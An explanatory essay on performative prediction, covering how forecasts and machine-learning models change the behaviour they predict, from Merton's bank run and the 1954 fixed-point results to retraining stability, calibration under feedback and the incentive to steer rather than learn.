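# Prediction versus production: whether machine-learning systems change the human behaviour they predict

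## What is the difference between predicting behaviour and producing it?

Predictive models are computer programs that use patterns in past data to estimate something unknown. Many of them estimate what people will do, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a patient will return to hospital, or how long a viewer will watch a video. Organisations usually act on these estimates. For example, a video platform may estimate how many minutes a visitor would spend on each of several thousand clips, then put the clips with the highest estimates at the top of her page. Suppose the estimate for a cooking video is six minutes. The platform puts the video at the top, and she notices it and watches for six minutes. If it had been on the twentieth page, she would never have come across it.

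Predicting behaviour means estimating what people will do, while producing it means causing them to do it. A forecast can do both, only one, or neither. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of machine-learning research on performativity, the causal influence of a prediction on the thing it predicts, gives an example of a forecast that does both: a model predicts that a visitor will like a video, so the platform displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click. If the visitor clicks, the prediction may be right largely because the platform acted on it.

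A prediction here is a claim about an outcome the predictor has not yet observed. It may be a yes or no, a quantity or a probability. Accuracy is how close predictions come to outcomes. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a forecaster is calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. A calibrated forecast can still be nearly useless. In a town where it rains three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help distinguish wet days from dry ones.

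Neither measure shows why the outcome happened. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of the field by Fybish and Susnjak (2025), discusses hospital models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. Suppose such a model gives a group of patients a 90% chance of dying, their doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because of that estimate, and nine in ten die. The model's calibration is excellent, but it doesn't show how many patients would have lived with treatment. Answering that requires knowing the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the prediction or with a different one.

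The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who proved in 1954 that under certain conditions a published forecast can come true even when people react to it, distinguished private predictions from public ones. A prediction is public if it reaches a person or system that can react to it, and private otherwise. A credit score that the applicant never sees is public in this sense because the bank sees it. A feedback loop is a cycle in which a model's output affects the data on which the model or its successor is trained or run. Feedback loops and performativity often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A lender that trains its next model only on the loans its last model approved has a feedback loop, even if approval did not affect anyone's ability to repay. A single forecast that starts a panic is performative but involves no loop.

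### Being right and having an effect

Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, describes an election in which a forecast's accuracy depends almost entirely on whether the forecaster announces it. Smith and Jones are running for president. Smith leads by nine votes among decided voters, and ten undecided voters will each flip a coin. A respected analyst, working from unpublished polls, concludes that Jones will win. If she keeps quiet, Jones needs all ten coins to land in his favour, a chance of 1 in 1,024. If she announces her forecast on television, eighteen people who had not planned to vote join the bandwagon and turn out for Jones. Jones then leads by nine, and Smith needs all ten coins to win.

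The forecast and the quality of the work behind it are the same in both cases. The table illustrates the other combinations with a wheat forecast that the philosopher Roger Buck used in 1963.

| | No influence on the outcome | Influence on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The analyst privately forecasts a win for Smith, and Smith wins | The analyst announces a win for Jones, and the bandwagon elects Jones |
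| Inaccurate | The analyst privately forecasts a win for Jones, and Smith wins | An economist announces a coming glut of wheat; growers switch crops and the glut never arrives |

A self-fulfilling prediction is one whose release makes its outcome more likely, and a self-negating prediction is one whose release makes its outcome less likely. These are in substance Kopec's definitions, though he writes "self-frustrating" for the second. Philosophers had previously used stricter definitions, which required the release to change whether the outcome happened. The looser definitions are more useful for machine learning, where most effects are small changes in probability. Under them, a self-fulfilling prediction can still be badly wrong, as when a forecast of 90% turnout raises turnout from 50% to 60%. A prediction can also be right with little help from its own influence. If the visitor was going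 to search for that cooking video anyway, the estimate would have been right even if the video hadn't been in the top slot.

A good track record can be weaker evidence than it looks when predictions influence their own outcomes. Kopec shows this with three voters, A, B and C, who choose between candidates X and Y by flipping coins. An analyst hypothesises that A will vote for X, and so predicts that X will win. If she tells nobody, X wins with probability 3/4 when her hypothesis is true and 1/4 when it is false. A win for X is three times as likely if she is right about A, so it is decent evidence that she is. If she announces the prediction and this brings B over to X, the probabilities become 1 and 1/2, and the ratio drops from 3 to 2. In a variant where the voters react differently, it drops to 3/4, so a correct prediction counts against the hypothesis behind it. In another, it rises to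 4. If releasing the prediction guarantees the outcome, the ratio is 1, and the prediction's coming true is no evidence at all. King and Mertens (2023) point out in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* that people tend to trust a predictor with a history of accuracy even when they cannot explain its success, and that self-fulfilling prophecies, though true, do not deserve that trust so readily.

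### Four routes from a forecast to behaviour

A number in a database does nothing by itself. Somebody or something has to take it up.

The simplest way a forecast can change behaviour is for people to hear it. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's example of a self-negating prediction, drivers who learn that a road is clear switch to it and fill it up. Similar forecasts can have opposite effects depending on what people want, since drivers want to avoid a crowd and bandwagon voters want to join one.

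An official or clinician may also act on the forecast, and the person it concerns may never learn of it. Fybish and Susnjak describe a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank charges her a higher interest rate, and the larger payments help cause the default. In their two hospital examples, the effect depends on whether doctors respond to the risk score by adding care or removing it. A high estimated risk of readmission prompts follow-up care, which keeps the patient out of hospital, while a high estimated risk of death can prompt doctors to withdraw treatment, which makes death more likely. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) describes a prosecutor's office that uses a score to decide which cases to prioritise. The score then affects which witnesses the office interviews and which evidence it analyses, and so how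 viable each case becomes.

A prediction can change behaviour without anyone reading it when a system uses it to rank or allocate, as in the cooking video example. The visitor sees a page of videos but not the prediction, so she cannot believe it, disbelieve it or decide to prove it wrong.

Last, the predicted text may be what people read. A language model estimates which word is likely to come next, and a chatbot prints words drawn from those estimates. Readers therefore receive the predictions as prose and have no reason to think of them as forecasts.

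### Merton's bank and Buck's wheat

The concern that forecasts can change what they predict is much older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative and widely published economic forecast would change the activity it predicted. He concluded that this invalidated economic forecasting.

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) is the best-known account of how a prediction can make itself true. In its parable, set in 1932, a rumour of insolvency brings a line of depositors to a sound bank. The line frightens other depositors into joining it, and the run makes the bank insolvent. Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that then makes the false idea true. He thought this happened only in human affairs, since predictions of the return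 of Halley's comet don't affect its orbit. A footnote mentions but does not pursue the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", in which a prediction changes behaviour so that it fails to come true.

Merton's real subject was racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that Black workers broke strikes. Exclusion shut those workers out of many jobs, and employers facing strikes were among the few who would hire them. Many therefore did break strikes, and the unionists cited this as proof. Merton had some evidence that exclusion caused the strikebreaking, because it had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun admitting Black workers. This is a rough comparison, and the industries may have differed in other ways, but unlike the unionists' own observations, it is evidence of what happens when the prediction is withdrawn.

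Merton's definition requires a self-fulfilling prophecy to start out false, but Kopec's does not. The difference matters when a recommender system correctly guesses a visitor's taste and then gives her more of what she already liked. This is a self-fulfilling prophecy under Kopec's definition, provided the recommendation raised the chance that she watched, but not under Merton's.

Buck turned the idea into a set of conditions. In his wheat example an agricultural economist foresees an oversupply and a sharp fall in price; growers believe the forecast and put their land to other uses, and perhaps the price even rises a little. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, sets out what Buck required of a "reflexive" prediction:

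1. Its truth or falsity would have been different had it stayed private instead of public, or the reverse.
2. Its being public (or private) was causally necessary for people to hold the beliefs that moved them.
3. People believed it and acted on it, or would have done so had they heard it.
4. Something about its release or the consequences was abnormal, or at least unexpected.

Belief is central to this list and to Harel's account of self-fulfilling predictions. He imagines a scientist who publishes a prediction of how many newspaper reports there will be about scientific articles. Editors report on the prediction because they think it will interest readers, without forming any view about whether it is correct, and their reports bring the total up to the predicted number. The definition that most later philosophers adopted depends only on whether the way a prediction spreads helps to make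 it true or false, so this prediction counts as self-fulfilling. Harel thinks the prediction should not count, because nobody reacted to what it claimed.

The cooking video does not count by Harel's standard either, unless one attributes beliefs to the ranking software (he allows that advanced AI systems might in principle be agents of the relevant kind). It may also fail Buck's fourth condition, because a platform that sorts videos by predicted watch time is working normally. The philosophers' definitions fit wheat growers and doctors well but fit ranking and generated text badly, and machine-learning systems reach the most people through those two routes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's purely causal definition covers all four routes, but it does not distinguish a person who weighs a forecast and decides to act from a person who clicks on whatever is at the top.

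### Austin's bets and the option traders

The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), J. L. Austin first separated utterances that report a fact, such as "the door is open", from utterances that carry out an action, such as "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow". He called the reports constatives, which can be true or false, and the actions performatives, which can succeed or misfire. Ortmann (2026), in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, stresses that Austin went on to reject his own distinction. Telling someone that the door is open is also an action, because it informs or reminds them. Austin instead described three things that any speaker does: uttering words with a meaning (the locutionary act), doing something in uttering them, such as betting or threatening (the illocutionary act), and affecting people by uttering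 them, for example by alarming them (the perlocutionary act).

The sociologists Michel Callon and Donald MacKenzie applied the word "performativity" to economics, arguing that economic theory helps to make the markets it describes. In a 2006 book on financial models, MacKenzie distinguished grades of performativity, which *Performativity* (Mäki, 2013) quotes in full. Performativity is generic when participants in the economy, or regulators, use some piece of economics. It is effective when that use affects economic processes. It is Barnesian, after the sociologist Barry Barnes, when the use makes economic processes more like the theory's description of them. MacKenzie calls it counterperformativity when the use makes them less like that description. In these terms, the cooking video is Barnesian, and the readmission score that prompts successful follow-up care is counterperformative.

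MacKenzie's main case was the Black–Scholes–Merton model, which Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. (This Merton is the economist Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son.) An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price, and the model gives a formula for what the option should cost, based on an estimate of how much the asset's price fluctuates. Black sold sheets of computed prices, and traders used them heavily on the floor of the exchange. On MacKenzie's account, the formula fitted actual prices better as more traders adopted it, though this took years and a good deal of institutional change. The fit did not last, according to Athenarium's *Derivatives, marijuana and thalidomide*, a summary of research by MacKenzie and his colleague Yuval Millo. After the one-day plunge of 1987, traders came to expect crashes, and option prices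 took on a pattern, the "volatility skew", that the original model does not predict.

Prices might have moved towards the formula because traders used it, or because it described rational pricing well and competition would have pushed prices that way anyway. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, reports that MacKenzie rejected as "crude" the claim that any formula would have worked if sufficiently eminent people had proposed it. Healy adds that people "perform" every market in the trivial sense that markets consist of what people do, and that this kind of performativity is not very interesting. MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, argue that people in finance are usually not "model dopes" who simply obey a model, and can often anticipate what using one will do. They describe a family of models, championed by the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, that people adopted in order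 to make the world those models depict less likely to come about.

### Mäki's objection and the reply

Uskali Mäki, a philosopher of economics, thinks MacKenzie should not have borrowed Austin's term "performative". Saying "I promise" in the right circumstances constitutes a promise rather than causing one. Publishing an option-pricing formula does not constitute a market in which prices follow the formula. For prices to follow it, people have to learn the formula, trust it, calculate with it, argue about it and trade on it, and each step is causal. If causal influence through use were enough for performativity, Mäki argues, sociologists would have to accept that physics performs bridges. He adds that a promise to pay 100 euros is a complete promise to pay exactly that amount, while Barnesian performativity requires only that the world become somewhat more like the model. The distinction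 matters because financial markets also contain Austinian performatives, such as the "done" that closes a deal, and a researcher who uses one word for both the deal and the slow spread of a theory can no longer tell them apart.

Ortmann replies that Mäki has misread Austin. The illocutionary act may well be constitutive, but Austin's final account also covers the effects of an utterance on its hearers, which are causal. Callon and MacKenzie can be read as studying effects of this kind, and Austin's account allows these to be called performative. Other critics, including Francesco Guala and Mickey Peled, dispute the contrast between constitution and causation, because even a promise needs certain causal relations in place before it can count as one. Ortmann also criticises MacKenzie's distinction between generic and effective performativity. If traders are part of the market, their switching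 to a new model already changes the market, so the distinction fails.

Mäki seems right about the distinction and Ortmann right about the word. For predictive models the distinction is the part worth keeping. A risk score changes a patient's treatment only if a doctor reads it and responds, which means that the effect can be large in one hospital and absent in the next, and that a hospital can block it by withholding the score. Constitution leaves no such gap. (Generated text is an odd case, since printing a predicted word makes it the next word of the text without waiting for anyone's reaction, though what readers then do is cause and effect again.)

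Ortmann proposes sorting cases by what the claim is about. A claim is generically performative if making it has any effect on the world, and reflexively performative if making it affects the thing it describes in a way that bears on whether it is true. To tell whether a claim is reflexively performative, we therefore have to identify what it describes. A doctor who tells a patient that exercise would lengthen her life is making a conditional claim, which stays true or false whether or not she takes up running. The option-pricing formula may similarly describe what price would be rational under certain assumptions, whatever traders do.

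The six-minute figure for the cooking video can be read in both ways. If the model estimates how long the visitor will watch when the video is at the top of her page, putting it there meets the estimate's condition but does not make the estimate true. If the model estimates how long she will watch today, putting the video at the top helps make the estimate correct. Engineers can choose either target and may report the same accuracy for both. In either case, the platform changed what she watched by ranking videos according to the estimate.

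## Can a prediction stay accurate once people react to it?

Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with the mathematician John von Neumann, argued in his 1928 postdoctoral thesis that an economic forecast could not stay accurate, because people would act on it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that he believed the same problem affected all social predictions, but not forecasts of natural events.

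A forecaster might try to allow for people's reaction by working out how they would respond to her first number and publishing a corrected one. But people will react to the corrected number instead, so she has to correct again, and there is no obvious place to stop. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, describe this infinite regress as the original reason for believing that correct public forecasts might be impossible in the social sciences.

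### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Two papers from 1954 described how a prediction could stay accurate after people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon studied elections, in which a poll can help the candidate who is ahead (a bandwagon effect) or behind (an underdog effect). Both papers treat the outcome as a function of the published forecast. Call the forecast p and the outcome that follows its publication R(p). The forecast comes true if R(p) = p.

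Suppose a traffic service forecasts the share of drivers, p, who will take a certain bridge tomorrow. If it forecasts that nobody will, 80% take the bridge, hoping for an empty road. Each ten-point increase in the forecast lowers that share by six points, so the share who actually take the bridge is R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. The forecast is accurate when R(p) = p, which gives p = 0.5. The service announces 50%, and 50% of drivers take the bridge. If 65% would have taken it without a forecast, the announcement has kept 15% of drivers off the bridge, and it is still accurate because the service accounted for drivers' reactions.

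Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that such a forecast exists whenever the outcome stays within fixed limits and R is continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. A graph shows why for a single quantity. The forecast runs along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both from 0 to 1, and the two are equal on the diagonal. The curve of R starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge. Because the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal at some point, and the forecast at that point is accurate. For several quantities at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

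The theorem requires only that the equation has a solution, and the forecaster need not be able to reach it by trial and error. On the bridge, repeated correction would work. A first forecast of 80% brings 32% of drivers, a corrected forecast of 32% brings 61%, the next brings 44%, and the numbers approach 50%. But if the response were R(p) = 1 − p, a forecaster who started at 80% and kept correcting would alternate between 80% and 20% for ever, even though a forecast of 50% would come true the first time she published it. Roger Buck, the philosopher of the wheat example, read the theorem as a claim that the corrections eventually catch up with people's reactions, and Grunberg and Modigliani replied that he had mistaken its nature.

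A forecaster can know that a correct forecast exists without knowing what it is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster in the 1954 theory needs to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe her. If half the drivers ignore the traffic service and behave as they would have without it, a forecast of 50% now brings 57.5% of drivers to the bridge, and the correct forecast would have been about 56%. The service can know exactly how drivers respond to a forecast they believe and still be wrong because it misjudged how many would believe it.

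How much this matters depends on whether people want to match or avoid what others do. In Palacio-Vera's own model, people choose between two actions and revise their expectations after each mistake. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, while "trackers" do the same, like depositors in a bank run. If a large enough share of the group are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe her. If everyone is a tracker and believes her, a correct public forecast can be possible even when no correct private one is. Depositors, for example, will do whatever they expect one another to do, and her announcement settles what they expect, so her main difficulty is getting them to believe her.

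The theorem's assumptions can fail too. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in an economy where people trade under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. Barrow (1998), in *In short*, a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, objected that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete things such as choices. A voter, for example, picks one candidate or the other, with no intermediate option.

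Barrow is right about the mathematics, but the forecast error can be small for large crowds. With 1,000 drivers, the share who cross the bridge changes in steps of 0.1 percentage points. If each driver starts avoiding the bridge at a slightly different forecast, some forecast will be within about 0.1 points of the actual share. The objection is much more serious when all the drivers switch at the same forecast, or when one official decides for everyone.

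### When the response jumps

Some American school districts predict each pupil's chance of graduating, and counsellors often give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chance falls below a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 50%, a pupil at 49% would get help that a pupil at 51% with much the same record would not.

In an extreme version, help always works and pupils without it always fail. The outcome is 1 (the pupil graduates) if the forecast is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise, so no forecast can come true. A forecast below 0.5 is too low because the pupil then gets help and graduates, and a forecast of 0.5 or higher is too high because the pupil gets no help and fails. On the drawing, the curve jumps across the diagonal without touching it.

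Now suppose the forecaster tosses a coin for each pupil and announces 0.49 for heads and 0.51 for tails. Half the pupils get 0.49, receive help and graduate. The other half get 0.51, receive no help and fail. The average forecast, 0.5, matches the graduation rate. An auditor who rounds the forecasts to the nearest ten per cent puts every pupil at 50%, sees that 50% graduated, and concludes that the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. An auditor who rounds to the nearest one per cent finds that every pupil at 49% graduated and no pupil at 51% did, which is about as badly calibrated as forecasts near 50% can be.

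So the coin tosser is calibrated only for checks that treat almost identical forecasts almost identically. She is also no help to anyone who takes her numbers at face value. Every pupil gets a forecast of roughly even odds, although the threshold settles each pupil's outcome completely. (Someone who knew the threshold could read the outcome off the second decimal place, but then the number is working as a code for the counsellor's decision and has stopped being a probability.)

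Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an algorithm can always efficiently find a forecasting rule that is calibrated on the outcomes it brings about, whether people respond to forecasts smoothly or in jumps. The rule can be calibrated within many groups of people as well as overall. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data halves it. This is the same rate as in ordinary statistics, where forecasts don't affect outcomes.

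The proof starts from a harder problem, a game in which a forecaster names a probability and an opponent, having heard it, picks the outcome that makes the forecast look worst. Researchers have known for decades how to stay calibrated over many rounds of this game. The same methods work when people react to forecasts, however strangely, because people cannot make the task harder than an opponent who can choose any outcome does.

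One of these methods, K29, adds up its past errors before each new forecast, giving the most weight to errors made at similar forecasts for similar people. If outcomes have tended to be higher than forecasts near 0.4 and lower than forecasts near 0.6, K29 forecasts the value in between at which the weighted errors cancel. The next error then cannot systematically push the total up or down, whatever the outcome. After n rounds the forecaster has n slightly different rules, and for each new person she picks one at random, which serves the same purpose as the coin.

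K29's weights must vary continuously with the forecast, because otherwise there might be no forecast at which the errors cancel. The forecaster can choose weights and auditor's checks that are continuous, whereas the 1954 theorem required continuity in how people respond, which she cannot control. K29 also requires outcomes to lie within a fixed range, and forecasts may change outcomes but not the information they are based on. For instance, a forecast about a pupil can affect whether she graduates next year, but not her grades from last year.

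Perdomo then shows how little calibration may be worth. In his example, an event's true chance is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower if the forecast is above 50%. Again no single forecast is exactly right, and again a coin toss between 50% and slightly more passes every smooth check. Its average squared error is about 0.25, almost the highest that any forecast could produce here. This is the same as the variance of the outcomes, so the forecasts explain none of the variance. If the forecast were always 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time and the average squared error would be only 0.01. Always forecasting 100% would do equally well.

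In the school example, the coin tosser's error is almost as low as possible, because no forecast can get the squared error below 0.25. An auditor who has only the forecasts and the outcomes cannot distinguish this case from Perdomo's example, because the difference lies in what would have happened under other forecasts. In Perdomo's example, a forecaster who moved from 50% to 0% would make the event rare and so reach performative optimality, the lowest error available when each model is judged on the data it induces.

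### Retraining

Few organisations know their own response function. When a model's accuracy slips, most instead collect recent data, fit a new model, put it into use, and repeat the process a few weeks later. If people are reacting to the model, each retraining is another correction in Morgenstern's regress. In the bridge example, a service that always forecast yesterday's share of drivers would go through the sequence above, from 80% to 32% to 61% and eventually to 50%.

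*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded the machine-learning study of the subject, worked out when a prediction can stay accurate once people react to it. A model's parameters, written together as θ, are the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. The distribution map is the function that takes θ and gives D(θ), the data that would result from deploying the model with those parameters. It covers changes in the information the model uses as well as changes in outcomes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a family that buys books because a model predicts academic success partly from the number of books at home.

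The basic theory assumes that the same model produces the same data whether an organisation deploys it in the first year or the tenth. This is a strong simplification for anything that forms habits, and later researchers have relaxed it.

A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest error of all the available models on the data that results from its own use. Retraining on that data then returns the same model. Suppose 70% of a high-risk group of borrowers would default if a bank set their interest rates using a forecast of 50% (the arithmetic here follows a coin-tossing example in the 2020 paper). The bank charges more interest when its forecast is higher, and each ten points of forecast above 50% adds two points to the default rate. A model trained on the original data forecasts 70%, but once the bank uses that forecast, 74% default. The retrained model forecasts 74%, and 74.8%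 default. With further retraining, the forecast and the default rate both converge to 75%.

At that point the bank has an accurate model and no reason in its data to change it, although five of every hundred borrowers in the group default because of how the bank uses the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. Stability is at least easy to check. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that it requires looking at only one model and the data that model produced, whereas finding the best model overall would require knowing how every other model would have changed the data.

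The 2020 paper proves that retraining reaches a stable model under a condition on three quantities:

- Sensitivity, written ε, is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. The paper measures the shift by the earth mover's distance: if the data were a pile of sand, this would be the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, counting both how much sand moves and how far.
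- Strong convexity, written γ, is the least curvature that the loss can have. The loss is the penalty for a wrong prediction. If it curves steeply upwards on either side of its minimum, the data pin down the best model firmly.
- Smoothness, here written L, is the most that the slope of the loss can change when a data point or a parameter moves by one unit.

If ε is less than γ/L, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point.

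The proof tracks how one round of retraining changes the distance between two models. If their parameters start a distance d apart, then by the definition of sensitivity, deploying them produces data sets that differ by at most εd. Smoothness means that the slopes of their average losses then differ by at most Lεd. Retraining moves each model to the point where the slope of its own average loss is zero. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, these two points are at most Lεd/γ apart. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εL/γ.

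When that multiplier is below 1, every gap shrinks in every round, including the gap between the current model and the stable one. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that exactly one stable model exists. With a multiplier of one half, ten rounds shrink the gap by a factor of more than a thousand. In the bank example the multiplier is 0.2, which is why three rounds were nearly enough.

Retraining can fail if any of the conditions is not met. Under the school's threshold rule, a model trained on pupils who all graduated predicts 1 for everybody, so nobody gets help and nobody graduates. The next model predicts 0 for everybody, so everyone gets help and graduates. The forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 for as long as the school keeps retraining. Retraining can also fail when the loss has no curvature. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues construct a case in which the loss is a straight line,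 so the best parameter is always at one end of its range or the other. A tiny shift in the data is enough to move it to the opposite end, and retraining never settles, however weak the model's influence is.

This theorem requires much stronger assumptions about how people respond than the 1954 theorem does, but the forecaster doesn't need to know how they respond, because retraining finds the stable point for her. The stable model may not be very accurate, however, since it is only the best of the models she considered, on data that it helped to create. Perdomo's 2025 paper adds that, for yes-or-no outcomes, his calibrated forecasters are also stable if they pass enough checks, even if they explain none of the variance.

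The theorem also assumes unlimited data in each round. The 2020 paper shows that retraining on finite samples can still get close to the stable model and stay there, though the number of observations its guarantee requires grows exponentially with the number of features. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines how finite samples affect confidence regions, the ranges of parameter values that statisticians report as plausible. If chance makes this month's model slightly wrong, using that model shapes next month's data, so the error carries over. The usual confidence region allows only for sampling error in the latest round. In simulations that included an educational programme and a system for routing requests between language models, such regions could miss the stable point far more often than their stated confidence implied, and repeated retraining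 alone did not fix this.

### Strong influence and the stable signal

The condition on sensitivity limits the theorem to models whose influence is fairly weak. That is an awkward restriction for a video platform, where the position of a video on the page may matter more than anything about the video. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, sets out what can happen when the influence is strong. He assumes that part of the outcome, the stable signal, does not depend on which model the platform has deployed. The average outcome for each item is then

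α × (stable signal) + β × (deployed prediction).

Here α is the strength of the signal and β is the strength of the feedback. For watch time, the signal might be the video's quality, and the feedback comes from the video's place on the page.

Suppose a video's signal is 10 minutes, with α = 0.4 and β = 0.5. With a prediction of 0, visitors watch for 4 minutes on average, so the retrained model predicts 4. That prediction moves the video to a better position, which adds 2 minutes, so the next model predicts 6. Later models predict 7, then 7.5, and the predictions settle at 8, where visitors watch for 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8 minutes. The prediction is then exactly right, but half of the watch time comes from the position it gave the video.

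If β is 1.2, each extra minute predicted adds 1.2 minutes of watching, and the predictions never settle. Hardt's remedy is a penalty on large predictions, which engineers normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. A penalty of size δ divides each retrained prediction by 1 + δ. The predictions converge if the absolute value of β is less than 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty makes them converge however strong the feedback is.

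| Predicted minutes | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5, no penalty | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 | 8 |
| β = 1.2, no penalty | 0 | 4 | 8.8 | 14.6 | 21.5 | Grows without limit |
| β = 1.2, penalty of 1 | 0 | 2 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5 |

(No visitor can watch for ever, so on a real platform the straight-line formula would have to break down somewhere along the second row.)

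The penalty makes the predictions stable but wrong. When the model in the third row predicts 5 minutes, visitors watch for 4 + 1.2 × 5 = 10 minutes. The platform cannot correct this error by deploying double the prediction, because visitors would respond to a prediction of 10 minutes by watching for 16. In general, the stable prediction under a penalty δ is too low by a factor of 1 + δ.

The order of the videos stays the same. A second video with a signal of 5 minutes would settle at 4 minutes in the first row and 2.5 in the third, half the first video's figure in both cases. Within a row, every prediction settles at the same multiple of its signal, so sorting by prediction gives the same order as sorting by signal. That may be enough for a platform that only wants to know which videos to put at the top.

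Such a platform can also drop the penalty and instead rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt shows that their order will still converge to that of the signal under positive feedback of any strength, unless the first model ranks things in exactly the opposite order. In his example, a click depends 90% on where the platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, and retraining eventually ranks items by quality. His formula guarantees that the remaining discrepancy shrinks by at least a tenth per round. At that minimum rate, it takes 44 rounds to fall to a hundredth of its original size.

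A platform could measure its own influence from how its predictions change. In the first row of the table, they rise by 4 minutes and then by 2. The ratio of the second change to the first is 0.5, which is β, so the platform can calculate that the signal contributes 4 minutes and that the predictions will settle at 8. Two rounds of retraining are enough for this, but if the signal or the feedback changes between them, the ratio no longer isolates β.

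These results are proved for a formula, so how far they apply to a real platform depends on how well the formula fits it. The guarantee about order requires feedback to be equally strong for every item. Hardt also works out the case in which it varies, and the ranking may not be preserved. Suppose one video has a signal of 10 minutes and another has 8, with α = 0.4 for both, but the second benefits more from prominence, so β is 0.2 for the first and 0.6 for the second. With no penalty, the first settles at 5 minutes and the second at 8. Both predictions are accurate, but the video with the weaker signal ranks first. Real videos probably differ in this way, since some thumbnails benefit more than others from a place at the top of the page.

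The signal must also be something that the model leaves alone. If months of recommendations change what visitors enjoy, then the signal moves with the model, and retraining no longer has a fixed target. Nor does the signal have to be quality. The mathematics applies to any part of the outcome that does not depend on the deployed model, so if a misleading title adds two minutes of watching under every ranking, those two minutes belong to the signal as well. (In the version for language models that learn partly from generated text, fresh human text plays the part of the signal.)

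Finally, every kind of item has to keep appearing in the data. Even if the model drastically changes how often visitors come across a video, the next model can still learn from the average watch time of those who do see it. But if a low prediction means that nobody sees the video, there is no watch time with which to correct the prediction. Similarly, a bank never learns whether the applicants it turns down would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies such unobserved outcomes.

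## Does rewarding accuracy reward changing people?

A bank or a video platform that retrains its model does not consider how people would have behaved under a different one. An organisation that did would be looking for the performatively optimal model, the one with the lowest performative risk. Performative risk is a model's average error on the data that results from deploying it.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into two parts. Call the model now in use φ and a possible replacement θ, and write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average error that θ would make on the data that φ has produced. The performative risk of θ is then

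Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first part measures how well the replacement fits people as they behave now, and an organisation lowers it by learning. The part in brackets measures how much the error changes because people respond to the replacement, and an organisation lowers it by steering. The equation is true by definition, since the first and last terms cancel, but it shows that a reward for low error after deployment rewards learning and steering at the same rate.

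### When the honest forecast scores worst

Suppose a newspaper forecasts whether a music festival will sell out, and a high forecast makes readers hurry to buy tickets. If the paper publishes a probability of p, the festival sells out with probability 0.2 + 0.6p. If the paper keeps updating its forecast to the probability that the previous forecast produced, the forecast approaches 50%. Starting from 30%, for example, it moves to 38%, then 43%, then 46%. Only 50% is an honest forecast, in the sense that it matches the probability of a sellout after publication.

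For an event with probability q, the expected squared error of a forecast is q(1 − q), which measures how unpredictable the event is, plus the square of the gap between the forecast and q.

| Forecast | Chance of selling out | Unpredictability | Squared gap | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.200 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.228 | 0.010 | 0.238 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
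| 75% | 65% | 0.228 | 0.010 | 0.238 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.200 |

The honest forecast has the highest error of any forecast the paper could publish. Forecasts of 0% and 100% each miss the true rate by 20 points, but they also make the result easier to predict, which lowers the error by more than the miss raises it. In terms of learning, a paper that moves from 50% to 100% fits the existing data much worse. Its error on festivals that sell out half the time would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. But the new forecast also steers by changing how often festivals sell out, which lowers the error by 0.3, to 0.2.

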